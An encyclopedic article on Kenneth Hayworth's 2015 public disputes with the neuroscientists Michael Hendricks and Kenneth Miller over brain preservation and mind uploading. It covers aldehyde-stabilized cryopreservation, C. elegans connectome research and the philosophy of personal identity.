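# Kenneth Hayworth's exchanges with neuroscientists who doubt mind uploading

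## Hayworth's case for preserving brains, up to September 2015

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running a computer model of it that is supposed to keep the person's memories and personality. Nobody knows how to do it. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who builds machines for mapping neural circuits, thinks people will probably learn how within a century or two, and that a brain preserved well enough today could last until they do. In autumn 2015 the neuroscientists Michael Hendricks and Kenneth Miller disputed this in print. Hayworth and the Brain Preservation Foundation, the nonprofit he co-founded and leads, replied.

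Hayworth earned a doctorate at the University of Southern California on how human vision encodes spatial relations among objects, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's page *Kenneth Hayworth*. As a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, he co-invented a way of collecting brain slices on tape for electron microscopy. He then moved to Janelia, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's research campus in Virginia, to image larger pieces of brain. So he knows firsthand what preserved brain tissue looks like under an electron microscope, and he tends to discuss survival in terms of what is visible there.

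### What a microscope can show of a brain

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals and passes them to other neurons at synapses. At these tiny junctions, one cell typically releases a chemical that the next cell detects with receptor proteins. Ion channels, protein pores in the cell's membrane, help determine when a neuron fires. Synaptic strength is how strongly a signal in one neuron affects the next neuron across their synapse, and most neuroscientists think that learning works largely by changing it. *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space*, an Air & Space profile of Hayworth, estimates that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

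The thinnest branches of neurons are too fine for an ordinary light microscope. To see them, a laboratory fixes the tissue chemically, stains its membranes with heavy metals, replaces the water with resin and hardens it into a block. Hayworth explained the next steps in *Cryonics* (2011), the magazine of Alcor, a company that stores people at very low temperature after legal death. His Harvard machine cut the block into slices 30 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and collected them on tape. A scanning electron microscope then photographed each slice. A person or a program can trace a cell's branches and find its synapses by following its outline from one picture to the next. At Janelia he worked with a different method, in which an ion beam shaves a few nanometres off the face of the block between pictures.

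Researchers can map tissue like this in more or less detail. A wiring diagram records only which neurons connect to which. A structural connectome records everything visible in the electron microscope images, including cell shapes and synapse sizes, which give clues to each cell's type and each synapse's strength. A molecularly annotated connectome adds measured amounts of selected molecules, such as ion channels. Hayworth uses "connectome" to mean the structural connectome, which caused a lot of trouble in 2015.

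### The argument

In January 2010 Hayworth wrote the essay *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010). The title refers to an imagined patient who turns down life-saving surgery because it would stop all activity in his brain for an hour, and who then dies of a burst aneurysm. Hayworth predicts that our grandchildren will say something similar of us. He does not number his premises, but the argument there and in his later writing needs four things to be true:

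1. Lasting physical structure in the brain holds a person's memories and personality.
2. People can preserve that structure, across a whole brain, for as long as it takes.
3. Future scientists will be able to read the preserved structure and build a working emulation from it.
4. The running emulation would be the person.

Hayworth supports premise 1 with evidence from surgery. Surgeons treating some aneurysms cool the patient's brain to about 10 °C and stop the blood flow for up to an hour. Neurons stop signalling to one another, yet hundreds of patients have woken up and gone on to lead normal lives. It therefore seems right that memory cannot depend on unbroken electrical activity. But a chilled brain keeps all its molecules as well as its wiring, so the surgery cannot show whether memories are stored in anything an electron microscope can detect. Hayworth thinks they are stored mostly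 in the pattern of synaptic connections in the cerebral cortex and basal ganglia. The Air & Space profile describes the view that anatomical structure contains the mind as conventional wisdom among neuroscientists, but still a hypothesis.

Hayworth illustrates premise 3 with a long scene set in 2110. Technicians fix a woman's brain, embed it in resin and cut it into strips a tenth of a millimetre thick. Thousands of machines scan the strips, removing five nanometres at a time, so each strip takes 20,000 passes. A computer traces every neuron and estimates the type and strength of every synapse. It then interprets the map using another century of neuroscience research. Finally, the operators start the simulation in a state like that of a patient waking from surgery and connect it to a robot body.

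The hard part is interpreting the images, because a still image can show a synapse without showing how it behaves. Hayworth answers that scientists will learn how each type of neuron and synapse behaves from experiments on other, living brains, and then apply that knowledge to one person's map. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, from September 2015, he imagined decades of such "side" experiments and spoke of the knowledge we should have by 2100 or 2200. The best evidence he had offered, in the 2011 Alcor article, came from the retina. Researchers had recorded neurons in living retinal tissue, then embedded and traced the same tissue, and found that they could predict what the cells had done from how they were connected. This was a success for inferring function from structure, but it is a long way from reading a memory, since the retina is a regular, well-studied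 circuit whose function was already known.

The engineering is daunting too. According to Air & Space, scanning one human brain at the resolution Hayworth wants would have taken a million electron microscopes ten years with the technology of the time. In a 2012 journal article, quoted at second hand in Fight Aging!'s *A Profile of Kenneth Hayworth, Brain Preservation Prize Founder* (2012), Hayworth himself called uploading an "enormous engineering challenge" that needs no radically new science. In *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading*, Hayworth (2015) insisted that the discussion must be about what the distant future may allow. That is a fair rule, because a preserved brain can wait. But it also means that most objections based on present ignorance don't count against premise 3, and that the premise is very hard to test.

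For premise 4, Hayworth divides the self into what he calls the "POVself" and the "MEMself". The POVself is a person's experience from moment to moment. The MEMself is the store of memories, skills and habits of perception that a lifetime has built into the brain's circuits. He argues that very little in the POVself is unique to anyone. Some stroke patients lose the whole left side of their visual world and don't notice that anything is missing. The MEMself makes Ken different from his friend John, so on this view a procedure that copies Ken's MEMself and sets it running has saved Ken.

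Hayworth then imagines John going through a perfect copying machine. Beforehand, John agrees that it makes no difference which of the two resulting Johns the experimenter jabs with a pin. Afterwards, the John who is about to be jabbed is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth thinks this reaction is simply illogical and comes from an instinct that evolved in creatures who never had copies.

The stroke cases show that people can be terrible judges of what they have lost, but not which self a person ought to care about. Hayworth more or less concedes this when he writes that science gives facts, not value judgments, and that how to weigh the two selves is a personal preference. By his own account, then, premise 4 is partly a choice, which fits poorly with the essay's claim that doubters are making a mistake about the science.

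### The prize

Premise 2 was the one that a laboratory could start testing at once. On 12 June 2010 the Brain Preservation Foundation offered a $100,000 prize for preserving brains. Under its *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010), a quarter would go to the first team to preserve the brain of a mouse or similar small mammal. The rest would go to the first team to preserve a large brain, such as a pig's, by a surgical method suitable for a hospital and potentially costing less than $20,000 per patient.

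The judges wanted two kinds of evidence from the electron microscope. They would survey the brain at one-millimetre intervals from top to bottom, looking for cracks, holes and broken membranes. They would also take at least three small blocks, each at least a hundredth of a millimetre on a side, and check that they could in principle trace every branch and synapse inside. Three blocks of the minimum size make up less than one part in a hundred million of a mouse brain, so the claim that the *whole* connectome survives depends on the survey. Each team had to succeed twice, the second time with a foundation representative watching. It also had to make a convincing case that the brain would keep for more than 100 years, and publish the method in a peer-reviewed journal.

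The judges compared each brain with "gold standard" pictures from the scientific literature, and most such pictures show chemically fixed tissue. In *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015) compared fixed mouse cortex with cortex they had frozen very fast under high pressure. The fixed tissue had less space between its cells and fewer vesicles (packets of signalling chemical) docked at its synapses. A brain could therefore win the prize with the distortions that fixation normally causes. These distortions hardly matter for tracing, which laboratories routinely do in fixed tissue, but they could matter for anyone who hopes to estimate synaptic strength from the images.

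Hayworth aimed the prize at both cryonics companies and scientists. He was a member of Alcor at the time, "albeit quite skeptical", and he told readers of the Alcor magazine that the company owed its customers proof. The few published micrographs he had found showed recognisable but distorted tissue and did not convince him. He also complained that scientists had dismissed long-term preservation nearly 50 years earlier and never reconsidered it. Cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperature, had always demanded a revived animal. Hayworth thought neuroscientists would need only proof that the connections between neurons survive. He wrote that thousands of them were ready to accept the practice on that evidence, and that he expected a "watershed change in attitude" once teams made real progress.

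By 2015 Hayworth was speaking more harshly about the companies. He described the prize as a challenge to "put up or shut up", said that their methods had failed to meet its standard even under ideal laboratory conditions, and wished they would stop selling the service until they had evidence from animals. He later gave up his own arrangements with Alcor.

### Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation

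The method that eventually won came from 21st Century Medicine, a cryobiology company. Its researchers first tried vitrification alone, which means replacing much of the brain's water with antifreeze and cooling the tissue until it turns to a glass-like solid without ice crystals. This prevented ice, but water left the brain faster than the antifreeze drawing it out could get in, and the brain shrank to about half its size. The neurons were too squashed to trace under the microscope. The problem still occurred in the 2026 mouse study *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, where the first attempts at pumping antifreeze gradually through whole unfixed brains left them at about 45% of normal mass.

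Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC) gets round this by fixing the brain first. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* and an interview from after the first award, Ford and Hayworth's *Verifiable brain preservation*, describe the steps:

1. The team pumps glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. This chemical ties proteins to one another and to the cell's internal skeleton. Almost all decay stops within minutes, and after an hour the brain could sit for days at room temperature without much change.
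2. The team pumps in antifreeze at room temperature over about four hours, until it reaches a concentration of 65%. The fixed tissue and vessels tolerate this slow pace, so the brain does not shrink.
3. The brain goes into a freezer at about −135 °C and becomes a glassy solid. In that state, Hayworth thinks, it could last unchanged for centuries.

To check the result, the researchers warm the brain, wash out the antifreeze, and slice and stain the tissue for the electron microscope. By September 2015 Hayworth had imaged samples from rabbit and pig brains himself and found that he could trace the neurons.

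*Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (2026), by Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, gives one reason to keep a fixed brain cold. Fixed tissue stored in liquid can keep its shape for many decades, but antibodies gradually become less able to bind to some of its molecules. That would be a serious loss to anyone who later wanted a molecularly annotated connectome.

Hayworth told Ford that fixation "definitely kills you". Glutaraldehyde stops proteins from working by bonding them in place, and nobody knows how to undo those bonds throughout a brain, so warming the brain would not revive it. The foundation's 2010 rules mentioned molecule-by-molecule repair as a distant possibility, but for practical purposes ASC rules out reviving the original tissue, which is what most cryonics customers hope for. The procedure therefore makes sense only for someone who accepts premises 3 and 4. In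 a letter supporting it, Hayworth (2018) wrote of patients whose "uploaded mind" might wake in a synthetic body, but acknowledged that no known method can retrieve the preserved information.

Hayworth expects ASC to preserve most of the chemical information at synapses as well as the connections, because researchers can still use antibodies to locate many proteins in tissue fixed with glutaraldehyde. But he said of the prize, "The only thing that we were testing was the connectome." The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Prize Overview* also leaves open which molecular features memory requires, and promises further prizes if the connectome turns out not to be enough. ASC won the small-mammal stage in 2016 and the large-mammal stage in 2018, so premise 2 did well by the foundation's own criteria. Whether those criteria were the right ones depends on premise 1.

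### Kim Suozzi and the New York Times

On 12 September 2015 the New York Times brought the subject to a wider audience with Amy Harmon's *A Dying Young Woman's Hope in Cryonics and a Future*. Kim Suozzi had studied cognitive science and won a place on a summer neuroscience programme when doctors found that she had glioblastoma, an incurable brain cancer. She asked strangers on Reddit to help pay the $80,000 that Alcor charged to preserve her brain. Her father had refused to help, telling her, "We don't live forever, Kim." She died in January 2013, aged 23.

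Alcor used its ordinary antifreeze procedure, because nobody had yet tried ASC on a whole brain. The procedure could not begin until a nurse pronounced her dead, and the nurse took an hour to respond. A later scan suggested the antifreeze had reached only the outer part of her brain.

Harmon described Hayworth as perhaps the only mainstream neuroscientist who openly wanted to upload his own brain. She wrote that his belief that a map of synapses could be enough was controversial among his colleagues. Many of them thought that an accurate simulation would require a far better understanding of how living brains work, and perhaps the molecular identity of every neuron. Winfried Denk, who invented one of the main mapping techniques, could imagine a digital replica of a person's mind within about 40 years. Cori Bargmann, an architect of the US government's brain research initiative, did not know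 whether it would ever be possible and was sure it was more than 50 years off.

The story ended by reporting that a journal had just accepted the ASC paper. It therefore covered both a customer whose brain was probably in poor condition and a laboratory method that kept animal brains in very good condition. Hayworth wanted people to judge the two separately. When he answered his first critic, on 16 September, he began by asking the critic not to confuse what Alcor was selling with what might be possible in principle.

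## September 2015: Michael Hendricks, the roundworm and the question of copies

Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University who studies the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, criticized cryonics in *The False Science of Cryonics*. MIT Technology Review published the article on 15 September 2015, three days after the New York Times story, and Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics* reprinted much of it. Hendricks thought cryonics companies were borrowing credibility from connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, by suggesting that a person could be restored from a detailed enough map.

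Hendricks based his argument on the roundworm he studies, which has a little over 1,000 cells, 302 of them neurons. Biologists know all its genes, and they had known which neurons connect to which for 30 years. He argued that if any brain could be uploaded, or even roughly simulated, it should be this one. Yet he said a static model of the connections lacks most of the information needed. He concluded that "brain activity cannot be inferred from synaptic neuroanatomy."

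Hendricks's figure of thirty years was a little generous. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), the original reconstruction left a major gap among the neurons of the worm's nerve cord, and earlier attempts to fill it relied on unjustified assumptions. Filling the gap still didn't produce a simulated worm. According to the same paper, a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient, which is a milder view than Hendricks's.

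Hendricks explained the failure by pointing out that a synapse contains thousands of proteins and specialised fats, and that their exact composition gives it its properties. A modeller who knows only that a synapse exists can infer that one neuron may affect another, but knows almost nothing about how. He also made the much stronger claim that chemical modifications, states of gene regulation and the positions of molecules inside cells are what engrams, the physical traces of memories, consist of. If that is right, a scan that records only shapes and connections will miss the memories. He cited no experiment for this claim in the article.

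Hendricks also described these features as part of the "dynamic flux" of a living brain. AndreInfante, a commenter under Ruzeil's LessWrong post *MIT Technology Review - Michael Hendricks opinion on Cryonics* (2015), objected that people survive having their brains substantially cooled, so lasting memories can't depend on anything very transient. Hayworth's argument from aneurysm surgery is the same, and both are limited because a cooled brain also keeps its molecules.

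Hendricks ended by calling revival or simulation "an abjectly false hope that is beyond the promise of technology". He wrote that the people who profit from it deserve "our anger and contempt".

### Hayworth's reply

Hayworth agreed with much of Hendricks's criticism of the companies. He wrote that nobody should pay $80,000 without open and rigorous evidence that the procedure at least preserves the connectome, and that only regulated doctors should perform it. He even blamed the companies for the hostility he was meeting, because they sold unproven methods and so made civil discussion with mainstream scientists practically impossible. He disagreed with Hendricks about what should come next. He wanted hospitals to take over the practice and the law to let terminal patients like Kim Suozzi undergo it before their hearts stopped.

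He also answered the phrase "frozen, dead tissue" by citing work at 21st Century Medicine, where researchers had vitrified half-millimetre slices of rat and rabbit hippocampus, stored them for months and rewarmed them. The neurons still produced electrical signals, and their synapses could still strengthen, so cold storage doesn't have to destroy the molecular machinery that Hendricks cared about. A link post from the same year, *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived C. elegans worms*, linked to a study in which whole worms kept a learned memory through vitrification and revival. But the worms and slices were very small, and Hayworth admitted that nobody had done this with an intact rodent brain.

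Hayworth called Hendricks's worm example "incredibly misleading". He argued that scientists can't simulate the worm because they know too little about how its types of neuron and synapse behave, and that his decades of side experiments were meant to provide this knowledge. He then asked Hendricks whether someone who knew every electrical detail of worms in general would really be unable to tell from one particular worm's structural connectome if it had learned to avoid a smell.

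The question is a good one because it separates what all worms have in common from what one worm has learned. It shows that Hendricks's failure to simulate the worm doesn't make simulation impossible. But Hayworth had no evidence that the answer was yes, and researchers had already spent 30 years doing separate experiments on the worm. If that wasn't enough to simulate 302 neurons, "decades" seems optimistic for the 86 billion in a human brain.

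Hayworth had a stronger answer to the claim that a synapse's presence reveals little or nothing. Some of the retina's output neurons respond to light in the centre of their patch of the visual field and others to darkness there, and he thought anyone with the electron microscope map could tell which were which. Textbooks already list several major types of synapse in the visual cortex as excitatory. A "simple cell" there responds to edges at a particular angle, and he expected a complete connectome to reveal the angle. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, was planning to try this.

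These cases refute "little or nothing", but they work only because physiologists had spent decades recording from living cells of the same types, as Hayworth would agree. The cortical case is more interesting for uploading because the preferred angle varies from cell to cell, so reading it would reveal something specific to one animal. That information still wouldn't be a memory, and in 2015 reading it was only planned.

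Hayworth's last scientific argument came from artificial neural networks. If someone copies the connection weights from a trained image-recognition network into another network, the second gains the same abilities, even if the weights are somewhat imprecise. This shows that a pattern of connection strengths can store complicated knowledge. But an engineer copying a network already knows what each unit does with its inputs and can read the weights from a file. Hendricks doubted that anyone could get comparable information from a dead brain. Hayworth replied that electron microscope images give information about synaptic strength, a point that became more important when Kenneth Miller joined the dispute in October.

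Hayworth's letter was scornful, but its conclusion was cautious. He saw enough reason "to suspect that the structural connectome may be sufficient", given far more advanced neuroscience.

### Hendricks's answer and the hungry worms

Hendricks replied rather amiably in the comments under Hayworth's post. He thought they agreed about most things. He had no objection to research on preserving tissue, and he didn't regard Suozzi as credulous or ill-informed. But he was bothered by the sale of a service to dying people on the strength of technology that doesn't exist. He wrote that talking about colonising Mars is fine, but that nobody should be selling tickets in 2015. He was also annoyed that some outlets had reported a successful upload when the robot in question ran on a model loosely derived from the worm's connectome, with largely random settings.

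He added that he hadn't dismissed any possible future technology, though "beyond the promise of technology" is hard to read as anything but a dismissal. In the comment he takes the better position, that simulating a worm is possible in principle but the connectome isn't enough to do it.

Another commenter, JadedRationalist, pointed out a problem with the Mars comparison. If companies must wait until revival works, there will be nobody left who needs preserving. That seems right, so the lack of revival technology can't be a decisive objection to storing brains now. A company can demonstrate the quality of its preservation today, and both men wanted evidence of that quality before anyone paid.

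In his comment to Hayworth, Hendricks cited a paper that is the most useful evidence in the exchange, though his critics sometimes claim that he had no science to offer. Merkle, for example, writes in *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?* that he emailed Hendricks several times for references and finally received a link to the Brain Preservation Foundation's own website.

In *Role of synaptic phosphatidylinositol 3-kinase in a behavioral learning response*, Ohno, Kato and colleagues (2014) studied worms that learn to avoid a salt concentration at which they have gone hungry. They found that this training moves DAF-2c, one version of an insulin receptor, from the cell body of a taste neuron to the region where the neuron forms its synapses. Without that move, the worm doesn't learn. The researchers then used light to switch on PI3K, an enzyme that acts downstream of the receptor. This turned attraction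 to the taste into avoidance, as if the worm had been through the training, but only when they did so in the synaptic region and not elsewhere in the cell.

Hendricks recalled no evidence that the wiring or the shape of any cell had changed, though he said he would have to reread the paper. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had looked with an electron microscope. He concluded that "engrams are probably diverse and many could be non-structural."

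Later work from the same laboratory makes the example harder for anyone who hopes to read memories from a still picture. Tomioka, Jang and Iino (2022), in *DAF-2c signaling promotes taste avoidance after starvation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, studied mutants that lack INS-1, an insulin-like signal, and learn poorly. They engineered some of these worms to release INS-1 on cue. Releasing it during the later salt test restored the avoidance, but releasing it only during the starvation made the worms do worse. They also found that hunger makes another neuron, AIA, respond more strongly to changes in salt. They propose that AIA then sends INS-1 back to the taste neuron, keeping that neuron's receptors active. If so, the worm's memory lies partly in where a receptor is located and partly in how readily a different cell responds.

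A wiring diagram would not show that. Ordinary electron microscope images might not either, since the usual stains show membranes but not which version of a receptor they contain. The experiment is therefore evidence against Hayworth's confidence in the structural connectome, but much weaker evidence against preserving brains, because fixation should hold the receptor in place, where a molecularly annotated scan might find it.

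The worm may also be a poor guide to human memory. According to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025), a worm's long-term memories last from hours to about a day. A childhood memory that lasts 70 years may need more durable storage. Still, Hendricks said only that engrams are diverse, and one good example is enough to make that plausible.

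### Two meanings of "connectome"

Robert McIntyre, who developed aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation with Gregory Fahy at 21st Century Medicine, suggested in the same comment thread that Hendricks and Hayworth misunderstood each other because they used "connectome" differently. He thought Hendricks meant only a wiring diagram, while Hayworth meant the structural connectome plus whatever an expert with complete general knowledge of neurons could infer from it, such as which chemicals a cell's synapses use.

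McIntyre was surely right, and his diagnosis settles the most heated part of the quarrel. Hendricks said that a wiring diagram is insufficient, but Hayworth never claimed it was sufficient. Hendricks thought Hayworth was predicting that a worm must gain or lose connections when it learns, but Hayworth hadn't said that.

As for the taste experiment, McIntyre thought it unlikely that trained and untrained worms would look exactly alike in detailed images. That may be right, but for uploading, the difference has to be readable in a single animal and show what that animal learned. General knowledge of how a type of neuron behaves isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't include where a particular worm's receptors recently moved.

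McIntyre asked Hendricks which detail of a worm could be missing from both the images and the general knowledge. He also asked what a preservation method would have to keep for someone to recover a memorised password from the brain. Hendricks didn't reply in the thread. The receptor is an obvious candidate for the missing detail, but confirming this would require examining trained worms under an electron microscope.

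### The worm since 2015

The 2015 argument about the worm took place without a systematic record of how its neurons affect one another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) provided one in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. They held 113 of these worms still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and filmed how the others responded. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, one neuron reliably influenced the other in 1,310 of these pairs.

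The group then simulated the network to see what anatomy would have predicted, using the number of synapses as a guide to each connection's strength and gene activity as a guide to whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs that the model expected to respond strongly did tend to respond more, but the fit was poor overall. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Letting a computer choose the best strengths for the existing connections, and whether each one excites or inhibits, improved the fit, but agreement remained poor.

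One reason is that worm neurons also communicate without direct connections. They release neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that drift to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron named RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it activated several neurons that the model predicted would stay inactive. In mutants with defective neuropeptide release, those responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 more pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. Another neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner with one chemical, but a peptide makes it excite the partner instead.

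These findings support Hendricks, whose sentence about brain activity and synaptic anatomy seems to describe the 2023 results very well. They weaken Hayworth's position less, because he expected separate experiments to establish general facts such as which peptides a cell type releases and which receptors its partners carry, and the atlas is such an experiment. Randi and colleagues also warn that signalling by drifting peptides may work better in a very small animal than in a large brain. Their engineered worms were sluggish, and some of the mismatch could come from wrong assumptions in the model.

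The next result from the same Princeton group supported Hayworth's position much more. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint first posted in November 2024, Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues built a model in which one neuron can influence another only where the worm has a real connection. They fitted the connection strengths to recordings from some worms and tested the model on others. It predicted the responses of individual neurons 92% as well as they could be reproduced from the recordings themselves. Scrambling the wiring made the predictions far worse, and adding connections that the worm doesn't have didn't improve them. Signals passing through several cells in turn could explain many of the responses between neurons with no direct connection. "Most signaling is happening along the wires," Leifer told The Transmitter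 in *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025).

The group's other follow-up, also described there, suggests the opposite. Across most of the head, the clusters of densely wired neurons don't match the clusters that respond together, and the best-connected neurons on the two maps are mostly different cells.

So the wiring matters a great deal, but nobody can yet simulate it without first observing living worms. Hayworth proposed roughly this scheme. But the model predicts what worms have in common. The researchers didn't scan the test animals' own synapses or try to find out what any of the animals had learned.

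Smaller simulations have the same dependence. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modelled 15 neurons that help a worm switch between crawling forwards and backwards. To produce realistic-looking switching, they took the layout of the connections from the connectome, estimated the strengths and signs of the synapses from 22 sets of brain recordings, and fed in the recorded activity of 112 other neurons. They write that anatomy alone "does not predict activity", which is almost word for word what Hendricks argued.

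Later work also supports his complaint about the robot. For *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. They wired the fly's body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, even though worms have no legs. The researchers say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm brain equally well, because all the learning took place in the added network. This isn't evidence against uploading, but it does mean that lifelike behaviour can't show that an upload has worked. Anyone judging an upload will have to compare what happens inside it with what happens inside the original brain.

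As of September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the relation between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved, but notes that structure predicts function quite well in some movement circuits. Hayworth's question about the worm and the smell is narrower than any of these studies. To answer it, someone would have to examine trained and untrained worms under a microscope and guess which were which.

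### Two rooms

Hendricks also questioned whether even a perfect emulation would be you. He thought parsimony favoured the view that you and the replica would be two separate conscious beings. On that view, the upload would be "a new person who is like you", and you would have no access to its experience.

Hayworth replied impatiently that if someone copied R2D2's software and memory into a new body, nobody would worry about whether it was the same robot. He added that we don't ask whether one of two laptops with identical files can magically read the other's memory. He regards people as evolved biological robots and consciousness as another kind of computation.

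Hayworth then described a case in which you and an exact copy of you wake up in separate but identical rooms, and someone chooses one of the rooms at random and blows it up. To a materialist the situation is perfectly symmetrical, so it can't make a fundamental difference whether the original or the copy was inside. Hayworth called the opposite view "vitalism", the old belief that living things contain something beyond physics and chemistry. He compared Hendricks to a biologist who accepts evolution for every animal except humans.

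Hendricks replied that if someone made an atom-by-atom replica of him, neither would be more real or conscious than the other, and each would prefer not to be the one who gets blown up. He wrote that this preference requires only "behavioral adaptations for self-preservation", not vitalism. He also doubted that such far-fetched cases are any guide to what future technology will do.

The charge of vitalism fails because Hendricks never claimed that the original has some ingredient the copy lacks. He claimed that two brains have two streams of experience, which is ordinary materialism, and Hayworth's laptops illustrate the point. The example of the two rooms shows that being the original confers no special status, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost in the explosion, since someone who wanted to live has died.

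Hendricks and Hayworth both trace the fear to an evolved instinct, as Hayworth had done in 2010. Hayworth thinks the instinct is mistaken once copies are possible, while Hendricks sees no reason to overrule it. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would decide between them. Mike Perry, commenting under the Fight Aging! post, thought that the facts leave the matter open and that people may choose whichever consistent theory of identity they prefer. Hayworth had admitted something close to this in 2010, when he said that how to weigh the two selves is a personal preference.

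The two-room thought experiment also differs from uploading in a way that neither man mentioned. In the thought experiment, both versions are alive and each has a future to lose. After aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, the original brain is dead long before anyone runs the emulation, so the question is whether the later life counts as a continuation of the earlier one. Parsimony doesn't help Hendricks much here, because the fact that two living replicas are two people is little guide to a case in which only one is ever alive at a time.

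Many cryonics supporters would rather avoid the question of copies. The Fight Aging! post attacked Hendricks's article but agreed with him that a copy of you is not you. Biostasis' *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* accused Hendricks of conflating cryonics with mind uploading, because the more conservative hope is that future medicine will repair the same brain. Someone who shares that hope can leave the question of copies alone, but someone who chooses fixation can't.

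## October 2015: Kenneth Miller on what a wiring diagram leaves out

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, builds models of brain circuits, the kind of work an upload would depend on. On 11 October 2015 the New York Times published his essay *Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?* Miller was more open to uploading than Hendricks. SelfAwarePatterns' *The feasibility of mind uploading* (2015) quotes the passage where he sees no reason in principle why people could not upload a brain "in the very far future". But an upload would need details of "staggering complexity", and he thought preserving them in a dead brain was probably far beyond any existing method.

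Miller thought brain mapping had barely begun. According to the extract in Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, the best map so far covered a tiny piece of tissue with 1,700 synapses, and a human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many. His "wild guess" was that a complete human map was centuries away.

Miller argued that even a finished map wouldn't be enough. He allowed that a connectome might give the average strength of a synapse between two neurons, but the actual strength keeps changing. Every signal sent across the synapse can alter it sharply, for anything from thousandths of a second to tens of seconds. Over minutes to years, learning can alter both the overall strength and the pattern of those brief changes, and the details differ from synapse to synapse. Miller compared a map with one fixed number per connection to a description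 of air traffic that gives only the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

He then raised a subtler problem. Synapses must change enough for the brain to learn, but not so easily that new memories overwrite old ones. Miller wrote that the best current theories suggest each synapse continually adjusts how changeable it is based on its past activity. Two equally strong synapses could therefore respond quite differently to the same experience. He suspected that this is partly why a synapse contains more than 1,000 different proteins. This is the best argument in the essay because it identifies something specific that an upload would need and that a picture of a synapse might not show.

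Miller added that dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, also keep adapting, partly to prevent seizures. Chemicals from the brainstem and hormones from the body change the behaviour of whole circuits as people wake up, pay attention or want something. He concluded that recreating a person's mind might take "thousands or even millions of years". Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist considers problem of uploading the human brain* quotes his closing line, in which he wrote that people find their own solutions to the problem of death and that he did not expect reviving a mind to be among them any time soon.

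None of the extracts includes a calculation behind Miller's figure of millions of years. SelfAwarePatterns agreed with most of the essay but found the figure extremely pessimistic. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that complexity means little without considering the pace of progress, and that uploads would very probably arrive within a century or two. He added that there was "no real argument to the contrary", a claim about as overconfident as Miller's.

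A vitrified brain can stay in storage, though, so the length of the wait matters much less to Hayworth's case than whether the brain still contains what Miller said an upload would need.

The biologist PZ Myers, who wrote the Freethought Blogs post, set an even higher standard than Miller, one that Miller's argument doesn't need. He thought copying a brain would require capturing the position and state of every molecule in it at a single instant. A commenter objected that a copy only has to be as similar to you as you were this morning to the person who fell asleep last night. That seems right, and the recovery of aneurysm patients after an hour without brain activity also suggests it.

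### The foundation's reply

The Brain Preservation Foundation answered on 27 October with *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015). The post is unsigned, but the foundation's website lists it under both Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley, who wrote a book on the metaphysics of uploading. The third author is apparently John Smart, the foundation's vice-president, since the site gives this post the same author number as one Smart wrote alone. Hayworth does not seem to have been an author, and the post refers to him in the third person.

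The three began with Miller's concession and then disputed his timetable. Hayworth had compared emulation to a "moon shot project" that would take decades of heavy spending. The three argued that computing power had grown exponentially and that governments were now funding large brain projects. They expected validated methods of preserving human brains within ten years. Faster computers would help someone run an emulation, but they wouldn't solve Miller's difficulty, which was knowing what to put into it.

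Their most scientific argument was that the brain is noisy and redundant, so it is unlikely to depend on details at the scale of single molecules. This works well against Myers, but less well against Miller. A synapse may not depend on where any one protein molecule is, but may still depend on having 200 copies of that protein where its neighbour has 50. Noise in single molecules tends to average out, but averaging doesn't remove a difference in how many there are.

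The foundation also thought Miller had underrated existing models. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that had just published a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, represented hundreds of features of each neuron and did not give synapses a single fixed strength. But Miller had complained about fixed strengths in maps, and as a modeller he knew that models can do better. The Blue Brain team had modelled a typical piece of rat cortex using measurements from many animals. Their work shows that a computer model can include such details, but not that anyone could recover them from one dead brain.

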